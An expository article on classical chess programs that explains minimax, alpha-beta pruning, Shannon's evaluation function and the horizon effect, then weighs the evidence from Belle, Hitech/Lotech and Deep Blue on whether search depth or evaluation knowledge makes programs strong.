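# Evaluation functions and search in classical game-playing programs, and whether the goal can be changed

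## How a classical program chooses a move

A classical program for a board game such as chess, checkers or Othello chooses its moves by looking ahead. It generates its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to some limit. It then scores the positions at the limit with a hand-written formula, the *evaluation function*, and plays the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. Shannon (1950) laid out this combination of search and evaluation in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same combination, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). Many later engines use a neural network instead of the hand-written formula.

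Such programs have given rise to two disputes. The first is whether a program plays well because it looks far ahead or because its formula judges positions well. The second is whether a program given a different aim, such as losing, would pursue it as competently as the old one, and what that would show about whether competence and aim are separate. Both disputes depend on what the search and the formula each do, and the two are more closely connected than the short description suggests.

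### The game tree and the need to estimate

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the branches end where the game is over. The rules assign each final position a value, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These *terminal payoffs* define the program's *objective*, the result it is supposed to bring about.

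In principle, a program could choose its moves just by working backwards from finished games, labelling each position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under best play. This is possible because chess has no chance or hidden information, and the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move keeps every game finite. Shannon imagined two players who could do this in their heads. They would look at the board before the first move, and either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

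A real machine can't do this because there are too many possible games. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, because there are around 10^43 positions.

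Some games offer a way out. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, one can write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move has lost. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11) are such a position. With a rule like that, a program has to look only one move ahead: it moves to a position that the rule marks as lost for the opponent. Shannon thought that chess would probably never have a simple exact rule of this kind. What it has instead is a body of rules of thumb, such as that a rook is worth about five pawns, and he turned some of them into arithmetic:

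f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 when White has one more queen. (Shannon wrote each difference out in full.) K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and their weighted difference is the *material* balance. D, S and I count weak pawns that are doubled (two on one file), backward (stuck behind their neighbours) or isolated (no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file). M is *mobility*, the number of legal moves. Shannon described 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates. The dots stand for terms he left out of the illustration, and he suggests many in his appendix, such as passed pawns, rooks on open files, pins and attacks on the squares around the king.

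Here is the formula applied to a small position. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a2 and pawns on a6, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's move.

The kings cancel and so do the rooks. Black has four pawns to White's three, which makes −1. Black's isolated pawn on a6 adds 0.5, because a weakness for Black counts in White's favour. White has 20 legal moves (12 with the rook, six with the pawns, two with the king). Black would have 18 if it were Black's turn, and the difference of two adds 0.2. The total is −0.3, a slight edge for Black.

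White can win immediately by moving the rook to d8. This is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape, and Black can neither capture the rook nor block the check. The formula has no term for checkmate. However, a program that makes the move and then lists Black's legal replies finds none, with the king in check. The game is therefore over, and the program can use the payoff instead of the estimate.

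For that to work, the payoff has to lie outside the range of the estimates, or a program might choose capturing many pieces over winning. Shannon therefore gave the king a weight of 200. He called this an artificial way of including checkmate, and noted that any number larger than all the other terms together would do.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

A position at which the search stops and asks for a value is a *leaf*, and one move by one player is a *ply*. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces the word "ply" to Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program. Suppose that White looks two plies ahead, with three possible moves and three replies to each. That makes nine leaves, and the evaluation function gives each a score from White's point of view:

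| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +8 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +4 | −6 | +9 | −6 |

(The nine scores are invented, though the lowest values in the three rows match those in Shannon's own drawing.)

White cannot count on the +9 under move C, the best leaf in the table, because Black chooses the reply and would pick the one worth −6. Each of White's moves is therefore worth the lowest score in its row, and White should play A, which guarantees at least +1. This rule, called *minimax*, takes the minimum score where the opponent moves and the maximum where the program moves. In a deeper tree, the program alternates the two operations, working back from the leaves to the root. The rule assumes that Black will choose the reply that White's own evaluation function scores lowest, so the program models its opponent as a player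 with the same formula and the opposite goal.

Minimax takes a lot of computation when it evaluates every leaf. Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would require about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes for one move at a microsecond each. *Alpha-beta* gets the same answer with far less work. If the program goes through the earlier table row by row, from left to right, its best score after row A is +1. The first reply in row B scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less, whatever the other two replies score, so B cannot beat A and the program skips the rest of the row. In row C the first reply scores +4, which is higher than +1, so the program evaluates the second. That scores −6, and the program skips the third. It has evaluated six of the nine leaves and chooses the same move as before.

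In a deeper tree, the program keeps track of two bounds, alpha and beta. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already be sure of, and beta is the limit to which the opponent can already hold it. A branch whose value falls outside these bounds cannot affect the choice at the root. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* page quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy as remarking that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers had missed this idea.

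How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program took the rows in the order B, C, A, it would evaluate all nine leaves, because no row would set a standard that the next one failed to meet. If it tried A first and then began rows B and C with Black's strongest reply, it would evaluate only five. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, worked out this best case in general. For a tree with b moves at every position and a depth of d plies, the number of leaves is

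b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. With b = 3 and d = 2 this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the table. For chess, Marsland uses an average of about 35 moves per position. Four plies then take 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449 leaves, where plain minimax takes 35^4 = 1,500,625. Eight plies take about three million, only twice what plain minimax spends on four. So with perfect ordering alpha-beta roughly doubles the depth that a program can reach in a given time.

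No program orders its moves perfectly, since one that could always put the best move first would not need to search. However, *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, a technical text on parallel chess programs, reports that real chess programs come close. The formula is also not a strict lower bound in real games, where the number of moves varies and different move orders lead to the same position. Plaat's thesis, *Research Re: Search & Re-Search* (1996), showed that in these games the smallest set of positions that proves the minimax value is significantly smaller than alpha-beta's best case.

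### Trouble at the edge of the search

The savings let the program search deeper, but it must still stop somewhere, and where it stops can ruin the result. The simplest case is a capture on the last ply. A program that looks one ply ahead takes a rook with its queen, counts the pieces and finds a good score, but the count leaves out the opponent's next move, which takes the queen.

Hans Berliner, a world champion in correspondence chess and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, named the general problem the *horizon effect*. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he attributed the errors to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search. He treated the problem more fully in his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), where he argued that anything the evaluation function does not register at the leaf does not exist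 for the program.

Programs were already using a remedy for the simple case. Shannon had said that his formula made sense only in *quiescent* positions, those with no exchange of pieces under way, and had sketched a test for them. If a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, or a piece has more attackers than defenders, the program should keep searching, to a maximum of perhaps ten moves. In later programs this became the *quiescence search*. When the main search reaches its depth limit, a second, much narrower search follows only the forcing moves, in the simplest version only captures, until the position settles, and the program applies its formula there.

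That deals with the queen and the rook, but not with Berliner's main example, which Friedel (2020) retells in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. White has a bishop on a4 that Black's pawns are about to trap. A human player can tell at a glance that the bishop is lost. Suppose a program searches three plies and then follows only captures. If it retreats the bishop to b3, Black pushes a pawn to c4, and the captures that follow show the loss. So the program tries other moves and finds the pawn move e5, which attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the material stays level. If Black takes the pawn instead, White retreats the bishop to b3, and the three plies are used up. The quiescence search then checks whether any capture wins the bishop. None does, because Black wins it by pushing the pawn to c4, which is not a capture and so is left out of the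 search. The program therefore calculates that giving up one pawn saves the bishop.

A move later, the pawn is gone and the bishop is still in danger. The program repeats the calculation and chooses to give up a rook for a lesser piece, which again moves the loss of the bishop just past the search limit. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

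Deeper search pushes the problem further ahead but does not remove it. Marsland describes a position in which even an eight-ply search might score a doomed queen as safe at the expense of four pawns, each sacrificed to block the attacking bishop. People also learned to exploit the effect. In an article first published in 1983, Friedel describes playing a commercial chess computer from a lost position. He declined to capture a free knight and threatened it later instead. The computer gave up two pawns to delay losing the knight, and lost its winning advantage as a result.

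Berliner also identified the reverse problem, in which a program takes an advantage too early because a better form of it lies beyond the search limit. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search pushes the pawn at once because Black must give up a knight for it, which counts as a gain. White could instead have used two moves to bring the bishop to a better square, which Black could not prevent, and then promoted the pawn without allowing that exchange. This mistake is arguably worse than the one with the trapped bishop, because the player loses nothing visible and may never notice it.

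*Iterative deepening* helps a program choose a move within its time limit. A program that starts a six-ply search may run out of time before it has examined all its moves. So programs came to search one ply deep, then start again and search two, then three, and play the best move from the last search they finished. According to Marsland, early experimenters were surprised to find that the repeated search often took less time than going straight to the full depth, even though the shallower searches examine extra leaves. By the best-case formula with 35 moves, the searches to one, two and three plies examine 35, 69 and 1,259 leaves, which together come to more than half of the 2,449 examined by the four-ply search.

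Searching to shallower depths first can save work because it improves move ordering. The program stores the positions it has met, with their scores and best moves, in a memory table, and tries those moves first at the next depth. A four-ply search can examine anywhere from 2,449 to 1.5 million leaves depending on the order, so a good order can save far more than the 1,363 leaves that the three shorter searches take at best. Marsland notes that the method is not worthwhile without the table.

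### How the evaluation steers the search

The program uses the evaluation function to score the position at the end of each line it searches. In practice, the function also influences which lines the program examines and how far it follows them.

The evaluation function affects the search partly through move ordering. Programs try captures early, starting with those that take the most valuable pieces, and this ranking uses the same piece values as the evaluation function. Programs also record moves that caused a cutoff elsewhere in the tree and try those sooner. Both the cutoffs and the best moves that iterative deepening carries over from one depth to the next depend on leaf scores, which come from the evaluation function.

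The program can also start the search with alpha and beta set close to an estimate of the position's value, for example within a pawn of the current material balance. More branches then fall outside the bounds, so the search finishes sooner. If the position's value is outside that range, the program has to search again with wider bounds.

None of this changes the move that a fixed-depth search selects, setting aside ties. Good ordering and good guesses shorten the search, and the program can use the time saved to search another ply. *Forward pruning* can change the move, because the program discards some moves without searching them. Shannon proposed something like it. He called a program that examines every line to a fixed depth type A, and suggested a type B that would use a second function to decide which moves to explore, scoring checks and captures high and most other moves low. Later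 programs dropped a move near the edge of the search if the position after it already scored below the best alternative, on the assumption that the opponent's reply would only make things worse. That assumption fails in *zugzwang*, where any move harms the player who has to make it.

Marsland considered such methods generally unreliable and best avoided, though he expected sounder ones to be developed. He cited the program Blitz, which at first used a quick evaluation to discard some moves in every position. The time saved was often not worth the risk, and its developers moved away from the practice when they got a faster computer, a Cray.

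The program must also decide when to stop searching. Shannon's test for quiescence compares the values of attackers and defenders, so it is itself a small evaluation function. Berliner traced the horizon effect to the mismatch between the rules for the main search and those for the quiescence search, and his own program used one set of rules throughout.

This makes the dispute about strength harder to settle. Replacing a program's formula with a better one, even without touching the search code, may also change how deep the program searches in three minutes and which moves it discards. Part of the gain in strength would then come through the search.

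### What minimax takes from the scores

Minimax only compares the scores at the leaves. It never adds or averages them, so only their order matters, not their size.

Suppose a program replaces every leaf score v with g(v), where g is a strictly increasing function, so that g(x) is less than g(y) whenever x is less than y. The larger of g(x) and g(y) is then g of the larger of x and y, and the same goes for the smaller. Each minimum or maximum at the lowest level of the tree therefore becomes g of its old value, and the same holds at each level above, up to the root. Each move at the root now has the value g(old value), so the move that was highest is still highest. Alpha-beta also makes its cutoffs by comparing scores, so it skips the same branches.

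Cubing the scores in the table shows this. Row A becomes +27, +1 and +125, with a minimum of +1. The minimums of rows B and C become −343 and −216, so White still plays A. A program that assumes the opponent replies at random averages each row instead. With the original scores, the averages are 3 for A, 1 for B and about 2.3 for C, so it also plays A. After cubing, they are 51, 59 and about 192, so it plays C. Its choice, unlike minimax's, depends on the distances between scores.

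The values of finished games are on the same scale as the estimates, so a rescaling must also preserve their place in the order if it is to leave the choice of move unchanged. Suppose White can force a draw, worth 0, or play on in a position that the formula scores at −2. White takes the draw. If a programmer adds 5 to every estimate but leaves the draw at 0, the position scores +3 and White plays on. The estimates are still in the same order, but the draw now ranks below one of them. Doubling all of Shannon's weights or cubing the estimates keeps 0 at 0, so either change is harmless provided that the value of a win stays above every estimate and the value of a loss stays below.

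The result holds exactly for minimax and plain alpha-beta, but not for every technique programmers have added. Some techniques use margins that have to be rescaled along with the evaluation. One is a search window one pawn wide, which depends on the number the evaluation assigns to a pawn. Another is Shannon's suggestion that the program pick at random between moves of nearly equal value, so that an opponent could not win the same game twice.

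Changing the weights relative to one another, however, can reorder the leaves. In the rook position above, raising the weight of mobility from 0.1 to 1 changes the score from −0.3, a slight edge for Black, to +1.5, a clear advantage for White. Shannon pointed out that a programmer could alter a machine's style in this way. He wrote that high values on positional weaknesses would produce a positional player, and that closer examination of forced lines would produce one that goes for combinations. Neither change affects the payoffs for winning, drawing and losing.

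### Payoff and evaluation

In one of Berliner's examples, a program correctly maximises its evaluation function at each turn but makes no progress towards winning. White is a pawn ahead in an endgame and can win easily by walking the king around the side of the board to attack Black's weak pawns. Berliner predicted that the programs of the day would search five plies and move the king to the centre, because their evaluation functions gave credit for a central king. On the next move, the king would already be on its best square by that measure, so every king move would lower the score. The program would pick the smallest decrease and move the king back.

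The payoff defines success, and the evaluation function predicts the payoff for positions where the game is not over. A program stores both as numbers attached to leaves, and minimax treats them the same way. Shannon's formula even adds them together, with the 200 for the king standing in for the payoff and the remaining terms predicting it. A program that could search every line to the end would not need the prediction. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* page points out that a program with a perfect prediction would have to look only one ply ahead.

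A programmer could learn from experience with chess that 3 is too low a weight for a bishop, or that a central king is a liability while the queens are still on the board, and would then correct the formula to make the program better at the same task. No fact about chess could show in this way that +1 is the wrong value for giving checkmate, and a programmer who changes that number has set the program a different task.

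## The case that search makes the program strong

Programmers who credited a chess program's strength to its search could cite the program that dominated the tournaments of the 1970s. In 1973 it switched from Shannon's type B strategy, which searches only the promising moves, to his type A, which searches all moves to a fixed depth, and it kept winning. Shannon had wrongly expected type B to do better, so the early programs used it.

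### Why selection looked better

Shannon thought a type A program would be both slow and weak. It would need ten hours for its half of a 40-move game, yet it would look only three moves ahead for each side and stop there even if a king was in check. Human players could look much further ahead while considering far fewer positions. A world champion could work out combinations 15 or 20 moves deep. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in one of these experiments the master considered only 16 lines of play and 44 positions.

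Selection also seems more efficient when we count leaves. Without alpha-beta, searching six plies with 30 moves in each position produces 30^6 = 729 million leaves. A program that keeps only the five best-looking moves in each position can search twice as deep, to 12 plies, with about a third as many leaves (5^12, or about 244 million).

The hard part is picking the five moves. Shannon warned that the screening must not drop moves that merely look bad, such as one that puts a piece where the opponent can take it, because such moves are often very strong. Early selective programs often neglected good moves and played poorly as a result, according to Marsland and Björnsson in *From Minimax to Manhattan*. Even rare failures add up. Suppose a program has to find one particular move at each turn of a 40-move game, and its filter keeps that move 99% of the time. It will keep all 40 in only about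 two games out of three (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67). The filter also works inside the tree, where it can discard the opponent's best reply.

Meanwhile, alpha-beta had made type A need far less computation than Shannon thought. In the best case, a six-ply search with 30 moves per position evaluates 53,999 leaves instead of 729 million. This didn't settle whether type A was better than selective search, since a selective program can also use alpha-beta and still search deeper with the same computation. But a program that relies on alpha-beta alone never discards a winning move because it looks bad.

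### A program that only counted pieces

Gillogly (1972), in *The technology chess program*, described TECH, an almost pure type A program. It searched without forward pruning and counted only material at the leaves. TECH had a little positional knowledge, which it used once per turn. Before the search began, it scored its legal moves by rules of thumb and sorted them by that score (Rushton and Marsland, 1973). The positional analysis then decided between moves that came out level on material. Gillogly proposed the program as a benchmark that would improve by itself as computers got faster.

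Rushton and Marsland put TECH's rating at about 1300 on the US Chess Federation scale, the level of a weak amateur, where a master has about 2200. However, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, it finished second in the North American computer championships of 1971 and 1972. Cichelli (1973), in *Research Progress Report in Computer Chess*, used it as his example of a "brute force" program, which searches a large tree with a simple evaluation and spends little computing time on chess knowledge.

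A small position shows how a program that evaluates positions only by piece values can play tactics. White has a king on g1, a knight on d5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h3. Black has a king on g8, a rook on c8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is to move. If a pawn is worth 1, a knight 3 and a rook 5, White has 6 points and Black has 8, so the score is −2 from White's side.

White can move the knight to e7, where it gives check and attacks the rook. Chess players call this a *fork*. Black has to move the king to f8 or h8, and White takes the rook. The count is then 6 to 3, or +3.

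In a one-ply search, no move captures anything, so every move scores −2. In a two-ply search, the fork still scores −2, the same as most quiet moves. A three-ply search includes the capture of the rook, so the fork scores +3. Every other move scores −2 or less, so the program plays the fork.

The evaluation function has no term for forks, and a good one would be hard to write. It would have to recognise a knight that attacks two more valuable pieces and then allow for exceptions, such as a Black king on f8 or a Black bishop on h4 that could capture the knight on e7. The search needs no special rule for these cases, because the captures are among Black's legal replies. Shannon left forks, discovered checks and pins by a less valuable piece out of his evaluation function for this reason, writing that they are "best accounted for by the examination of specific variations".

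*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) shows the same thing on a larger scale with a well-known sacrifice. Material is equal, and White has perhaps slightly more space. White gives up a bishop for the pawn on h7, the Black king takes the bishop, and a White knight gives check from g5. A deep enough search finds that White then gives checkmate or wins material against every reply. Judging the position before the sacrifice well takes considerable chess knowledge, but even a crude formula can score the positions at the end of those lines.

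That leaves the evaluation function to cover whatever the search cannot reach. Shannon wanted it to measure advantages that last longer than the lines the machine calculates, and which advantages those are depends on the search depth. Suppose the opponent can win a weak pawn in eight plies. A program that searches six plies needs a penalty for weak pawns to detect the problem, whereas one that searches eight finds the loss by counting the pieces. A deeper search therefore makes up for some of the knowledge a program lacks. This is the strongest argument for search, and it doesn't depend on any particular tournament result.

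### From Chess 3.6 to Belle

David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University gave up selective search even though their type B program, Chess, had used it to win the first three North American championships, from 1970 to 1972. Chess used its evaluation function both to score the leaves and, earlier in the tree, to pick the best few moves for further search. In an account quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* page, they say they had become deeply dissatisfied with the move selector over the years, and they compare version 3.6 to a dinosaur. After a suggestion from Peter Frey, also at Northwestern, they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

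Chess 4.0 won the 1973 North American championship a few months after the rewrite, with little testing. Its successors won four more North American titles and the 1977 world computer championship.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selective version had also been winning. Slate and Atkin also changed much more than how the program chose moves to search. The 4.x programs used iterative deepening and a sophisticated memory table, and they kept the evaluation function in its own module. Slate and Atkin complained that in Chess 3.6 it had been hard even to find that function in the listing. At the 1974 world championship, Chess 4.0 lost to Chaos, which Marsland counts among the last selective programs.

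Belle beat Chaos convincingly in a playoff for the 1980 world championship. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built Belle at Bell Laboratories with special circuits for chess. Marsland considered the result perhaps the best evidence for deep search, and concluded that a deeper search more than compensates for an apparent lack of knowledge. A playoff is a small sample, though, and the two programs had tied for first over the whole tournament.

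Belle had also beaten Chess 4.7 in 1978, in a game between two full-width programs. In an appendix on that period in *CHESS 4.5*, Frey and Slate described Chess 4.7 as a victim of brute force, but they gave its speed as 3,600 positions per second and Belle's as about 5,000. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, each further ply multiplies the work by about six with good cutoffs, so being 40 percent faster adds only about a fifth of a ply. Something else probably decided the game. Measuring how much depth helps requires opponents that differ only in depth.

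### What one more ply was worth

Thompson got such opponents by having Belle play against itself. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarises his 1982 experiment, in which one copy of the program played another that searched exactly one ply deeper. There were five matches of 20 games each, from three plies against four up to seven against eight. Both copies used the same evaluation function, so any difference in results had to come from the search.

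Each additional ply added an average of 246 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating scale in chess. A player with a lead of that size is expected to score about 80 percent. The gain showed no sign of shrinking at greater depths. Simply adding up the five gains puts the eight-ply version 1,230 points above the three-ply version, about the gap between a grandmaster rated 2500 and TECH.

Condon and Thompson repeated the experiment in 1983 with every pairing of depths from four to nine plies, and other programmers followed. Heinz lists these results for fixed depths:

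| Year | Program | Depths in plies | Games per match | Average Elo gain per ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 | 20 | 246 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 | 20 | 217 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 | 16 | 195 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 | 16 | 232 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3–9 | 20 | 228 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 | 80 | 200 |

Lotech was a version of Berliner's program Hitech with some of the chess knowledge taken out. It gained more from each ply than Hitech did, as one would expect if search makes up for missing knowledge.

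The matches were too short to support exact figures, however. If the deeper version scores 15 out of 20, its estimated lead is about 190 Elo points. By the formula Heinz uses, the 95 percent range for its true scoring rate is 56 to 94 percent, or a lead of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz concluded that none of the experiments in the table had measured differences in strength reliably, and he estimated that detecting a decline in the gains would take at least 1,000 games per match. His own matches, which were that long, did find a decline. The difference between Hitech and Lotech could also easily be chance. Several independent programs gave similar results, so the short matches are better evidence that depth helps than of how much it helps.

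Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues, who built Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, extrapolated from such gains in 1990. They projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines followed beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. No human player has reached 2900. Regan judged that Deep Blue ended up between this forecast and a much more pessimistic one from Berliner's group. Soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Marsland and Björnsson estimated that it searched 50 to 100 billion positions per move. They called the chess knowledge in the programs of the time primitive by human standards, and thought that deep search partly made up for this.

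### Whether the gains carry over to other opponents

Self-play may exaggerate the value of depth. Two copies of Belle evaluate every quiet position the same way, so they rarely gain an advantage over each other through better judgement. Tactics within reach of the search therefore decide most of their games, and there the deeper copy finds nearly everything the shallower one finds, and more. A human opponent, or a program with a different evaluation function, can win in other ways, and an extra ply may help little against them. Berliner and his colleagues wrote in 1990, in a passage that Regan quotes, that projections of this kind had "time and again been found to overestimate the actual gain".

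The inflation in self-play affects the size of the gain, so 246 points per ply need not predict results against people. But the deeper copy still wins because of search alone, which no tournament between different programs could establish. Heinz acknowledged the open questions about rating differences in self-play but still considered it the best available method for investigating the dispute between search and knowledge.

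Games against people also provide some evidence. In July 1976, Slate and Atkin entered Chess 4.5 in the Class B section of a California tournament, for players with US Chess Federation ratings from 1600 to 1799. Frey reports that it was the same version that had played in the 1975 computer championship, now running on a more powerful machine. It won all five games against opponents rated between 1693 and 1784. Slate and Atkin were more surprised than anyone, because they had thought the program was weaker than that. One opponent called it the strongest 1572 player he had ever seen. A true 1572 player would have had at most a one-in-three chance of winning each game, and less than one chance in 200 of winning all five.

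Running the same program on faster hardware is the right kind of test, and the result is consistent with the self-play results. However, five games is a small sample, and the program had hardly any earlier results against humans for comparison. In February 1977, Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open against even stronger players, this time on an even faster computer.

Two months later the program lost to David Levy, an International Master who had bet that no program would beat him in a match by 1978. Frey thought Levy had exploited the program's inability to make long-range plans. These results fit the account of search as a substitute for tactical knowledge, because the program beat the Californians, who made mistakes within its search depth, and lost to Levy, whose plans extended beyond it.

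### Selection by means of search

Many later programs moved away from full-width search and back towards what Shannon called type B, searching some moves less deeply than others. Chess 3.6 dropped moves because its evaluation function scored them low, whereas the later programs mostly use the results of other searches to choose which moves to search less deeply.

One such method is the *null move*. The program lets the side to move pass, then searches the resulting position to a reduced depth, typically two plies less than usual. If that side still scores well enough for a cutoff, the program skips the full search, assuming that some legal move would be at least as good as passing. Marsland and Björnsson describe this as the most common form of forward pruning in the programs of the late 1990s. The assumption fails in zugzwang, so most programs switched the method off in the endgame.

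With *late move reductions*, a program searches the first few moves in its ordering to full depth and the rest less deeply. If it underrates a move at one depth, it can reconsider that move when iterative deepening starts the next round. Regan estimates that late move reductions can cut the growth in work per ply from a factor of about six to below two. At a factor of six, a ten-ply search examines about 60 million positions, and at a factor of two, a program could search nearly 26 plies with the same number. Those plies are searched less thoroughly, and a contributor to the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* estimates that an additional one is worth about 50 Elo points.

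Regan uses a match from 2014 to answer the worry that these shortcuts make a program unsound. A then-current engine on a smartphone heavily defeated one that was ten years older and ran on hardware fifty times faster. The extra speed was not enough for the older engine to exploit whatever the newer search missed. But the newer engine also benefited from ten more years of work on evaluation functions, and the match does not separate the effect of that work from the effect of better search.

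## The case that evaluation makes the program strong

Evaluation matters because some features of a chess position decide the game so many moves later that no practical search can reach that far. Faster hardware barely changes this. A program can account for such features only if its evaluation function includes them.

### Facts that lie beyond the search

In a *fortress*, the weaker side can hold out indefinitely although it is far behind in material. Suppose White has a king on g5, a bishop on d3 and a pawn on h5, and Black has only a king, on h8. White is four points ahead by the usual piece values, and the pawn would become a queen if it reached h8. But White can't drive the king away from the corner. The bishop moves only on light squares and h8 is dark, so it can never attack the king there. If White takes away every other square, the game is a draw by stalemate, because Black has no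 legal move and is not in check.

A program that only counts pieces scores nearly every position in this ending at +4. If White avoids stalemate, the fifty-move rule ends the game only after 100 plies, and White can restart the count by pushing the pawn. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine's search of all moves reached an average of 12.2 plies in three minutes, which is usually too shallow to reach that draw. So the program would choose this ending over one in which it is only two pawns ahead but winning. A single rule that scores such positions as 0 prevents the mistake.

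Deep Blue had rules of this kind on its chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes circuits that recognised some simple fortresses and other endings that are very likely drawn. Deep Blue also had tables with exact results for all positions with five or fewer pieces, which would cover the example above. But such tables grow too quickly with each added piece to cover fuller boards, so a program still needs a rule for those positions.

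Weak pawns are a less extreme case. Suppose a pawn weakness will lose White the game 40 plies from now. If each ply multiplies the work by six, a program that reaches 12 plies would need 6^28, or about 6 × 10^21, times as much computation to find the loss. If each ply only doubled the work, as the best modern reductions allow, the program would still need about 270 million times as much. Deep Blue followed some lines to about 40 plies, but only forcing ones, and a pawn weakness usually takes effect through quiet moves.

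The team that built Deep Blue had already given up speed for knowledge in an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2. Its evaluation hardware could not recognise *bishops of opposite colour*, where each side has one bishop and the two move on different-coloured squares. Neither bishop can attack what the other defends, so the side that is ahead often fails to win. The team corrected the scores in software, which slowed the whole system and caused numerous errors where the hardware and software searches met. Campbell and his colleagues considered the missing features important enough to justify these problems.

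### Hitech and Lotech

These examples show that knowledge can matter, but not how much it helps over many games. One way to measure that is to remove knowledge from a program and leave the search alone. In *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs* (1990), Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling did this with their program Hitech, and called the less informed version Lotech. Hitech was strong enough to beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a match in 1988, according to *Chess and Informatics*.

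By Heinz's figures, Lotech gained 37 Elo points more per ply than Hitech. At face value, it gained 5 × 37 = 185 points on Hitech between four plies and nine, though the matches were too short to rule out chance. The gains per ply also don't show how far apart the two versions were at the same depth, which matters most for this dispute. A program could gain less from each ply and still be stronger at every depth that is practical to search.

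### Between Deep Blue's two matches

Campbell later helped build Deep Blue, which lost its first match to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The match was tied after four games, but Hsu, who designed the chips, wrote that Kasparov then pinpointed the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. Hsu compared this with a 1984 match in which David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0, although they were about equally strong. He concluded that speed alone had evidently not been enough, because a human opponent learns where a program's knowledge has gaps and aims for them.

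After the 1996 match, the team decided the search was good enough. Campbell and colleagues write that they spent the "vast majority" of the time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function. It recognised over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400, and some of the new ones addressed specific problems seen in the games against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Hsu's first priority for the new chip was to fit in as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible, and his second was speed.

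The treatment of rooks shows how detailed the function was. Shannon had suggested a bonus for a rook on an open file. For each file, Deep Blue checked whether an enemy pawn stood on it (two cases), what blocked or guarded it (four), whether Deep Blue had its own pawn there (two), how many of its rooks were not behind its own pawns (three), and how close the file was to the centre (four). Each of the 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations had its own value. If a pawn on the file could capture an enemy pawn, a rook behind it got about half the value of an open file, because the file might soon open. Campbell and his colleagues say this feature was critical in the second game of the rematch, which Deep Blue won.

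In an ordinary program, every new feature takes time to compute, so a more accurate formula can make the program play worse by slowing the search. Deep Blue largely avoided this trade-off because its chips computed the features in a fixed time. A fast stage added up the piece values and other large terms in one clock cycle, and a slow stage went through the board file by file in 11 cycles. The chip could often skip the slow stage, because a search of all moves includes many absurd ones, and most of the resulting positions are too lopsided for finer points to matter. Hsu reports that at realistic depths only about 15 percent of positions needed the slow stage.

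Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5. The win does not isolate the effect of the evaluation, because the team had also more than doubled the number of chips and made them faster. Overall speed rose from 50–100 million positions per second to 100–200 million. Each additional ply takes six times the work, so doubling the speed adds only about 0.4 of a ply, and the extra hardware probably accounts for a modest part of any improvement. But six games against one opponent are too few to measure the improvement. Campbell and his colleagues credit the win to several factors and describe the large search capacity, the selective search and the complex evaluation as all critical.

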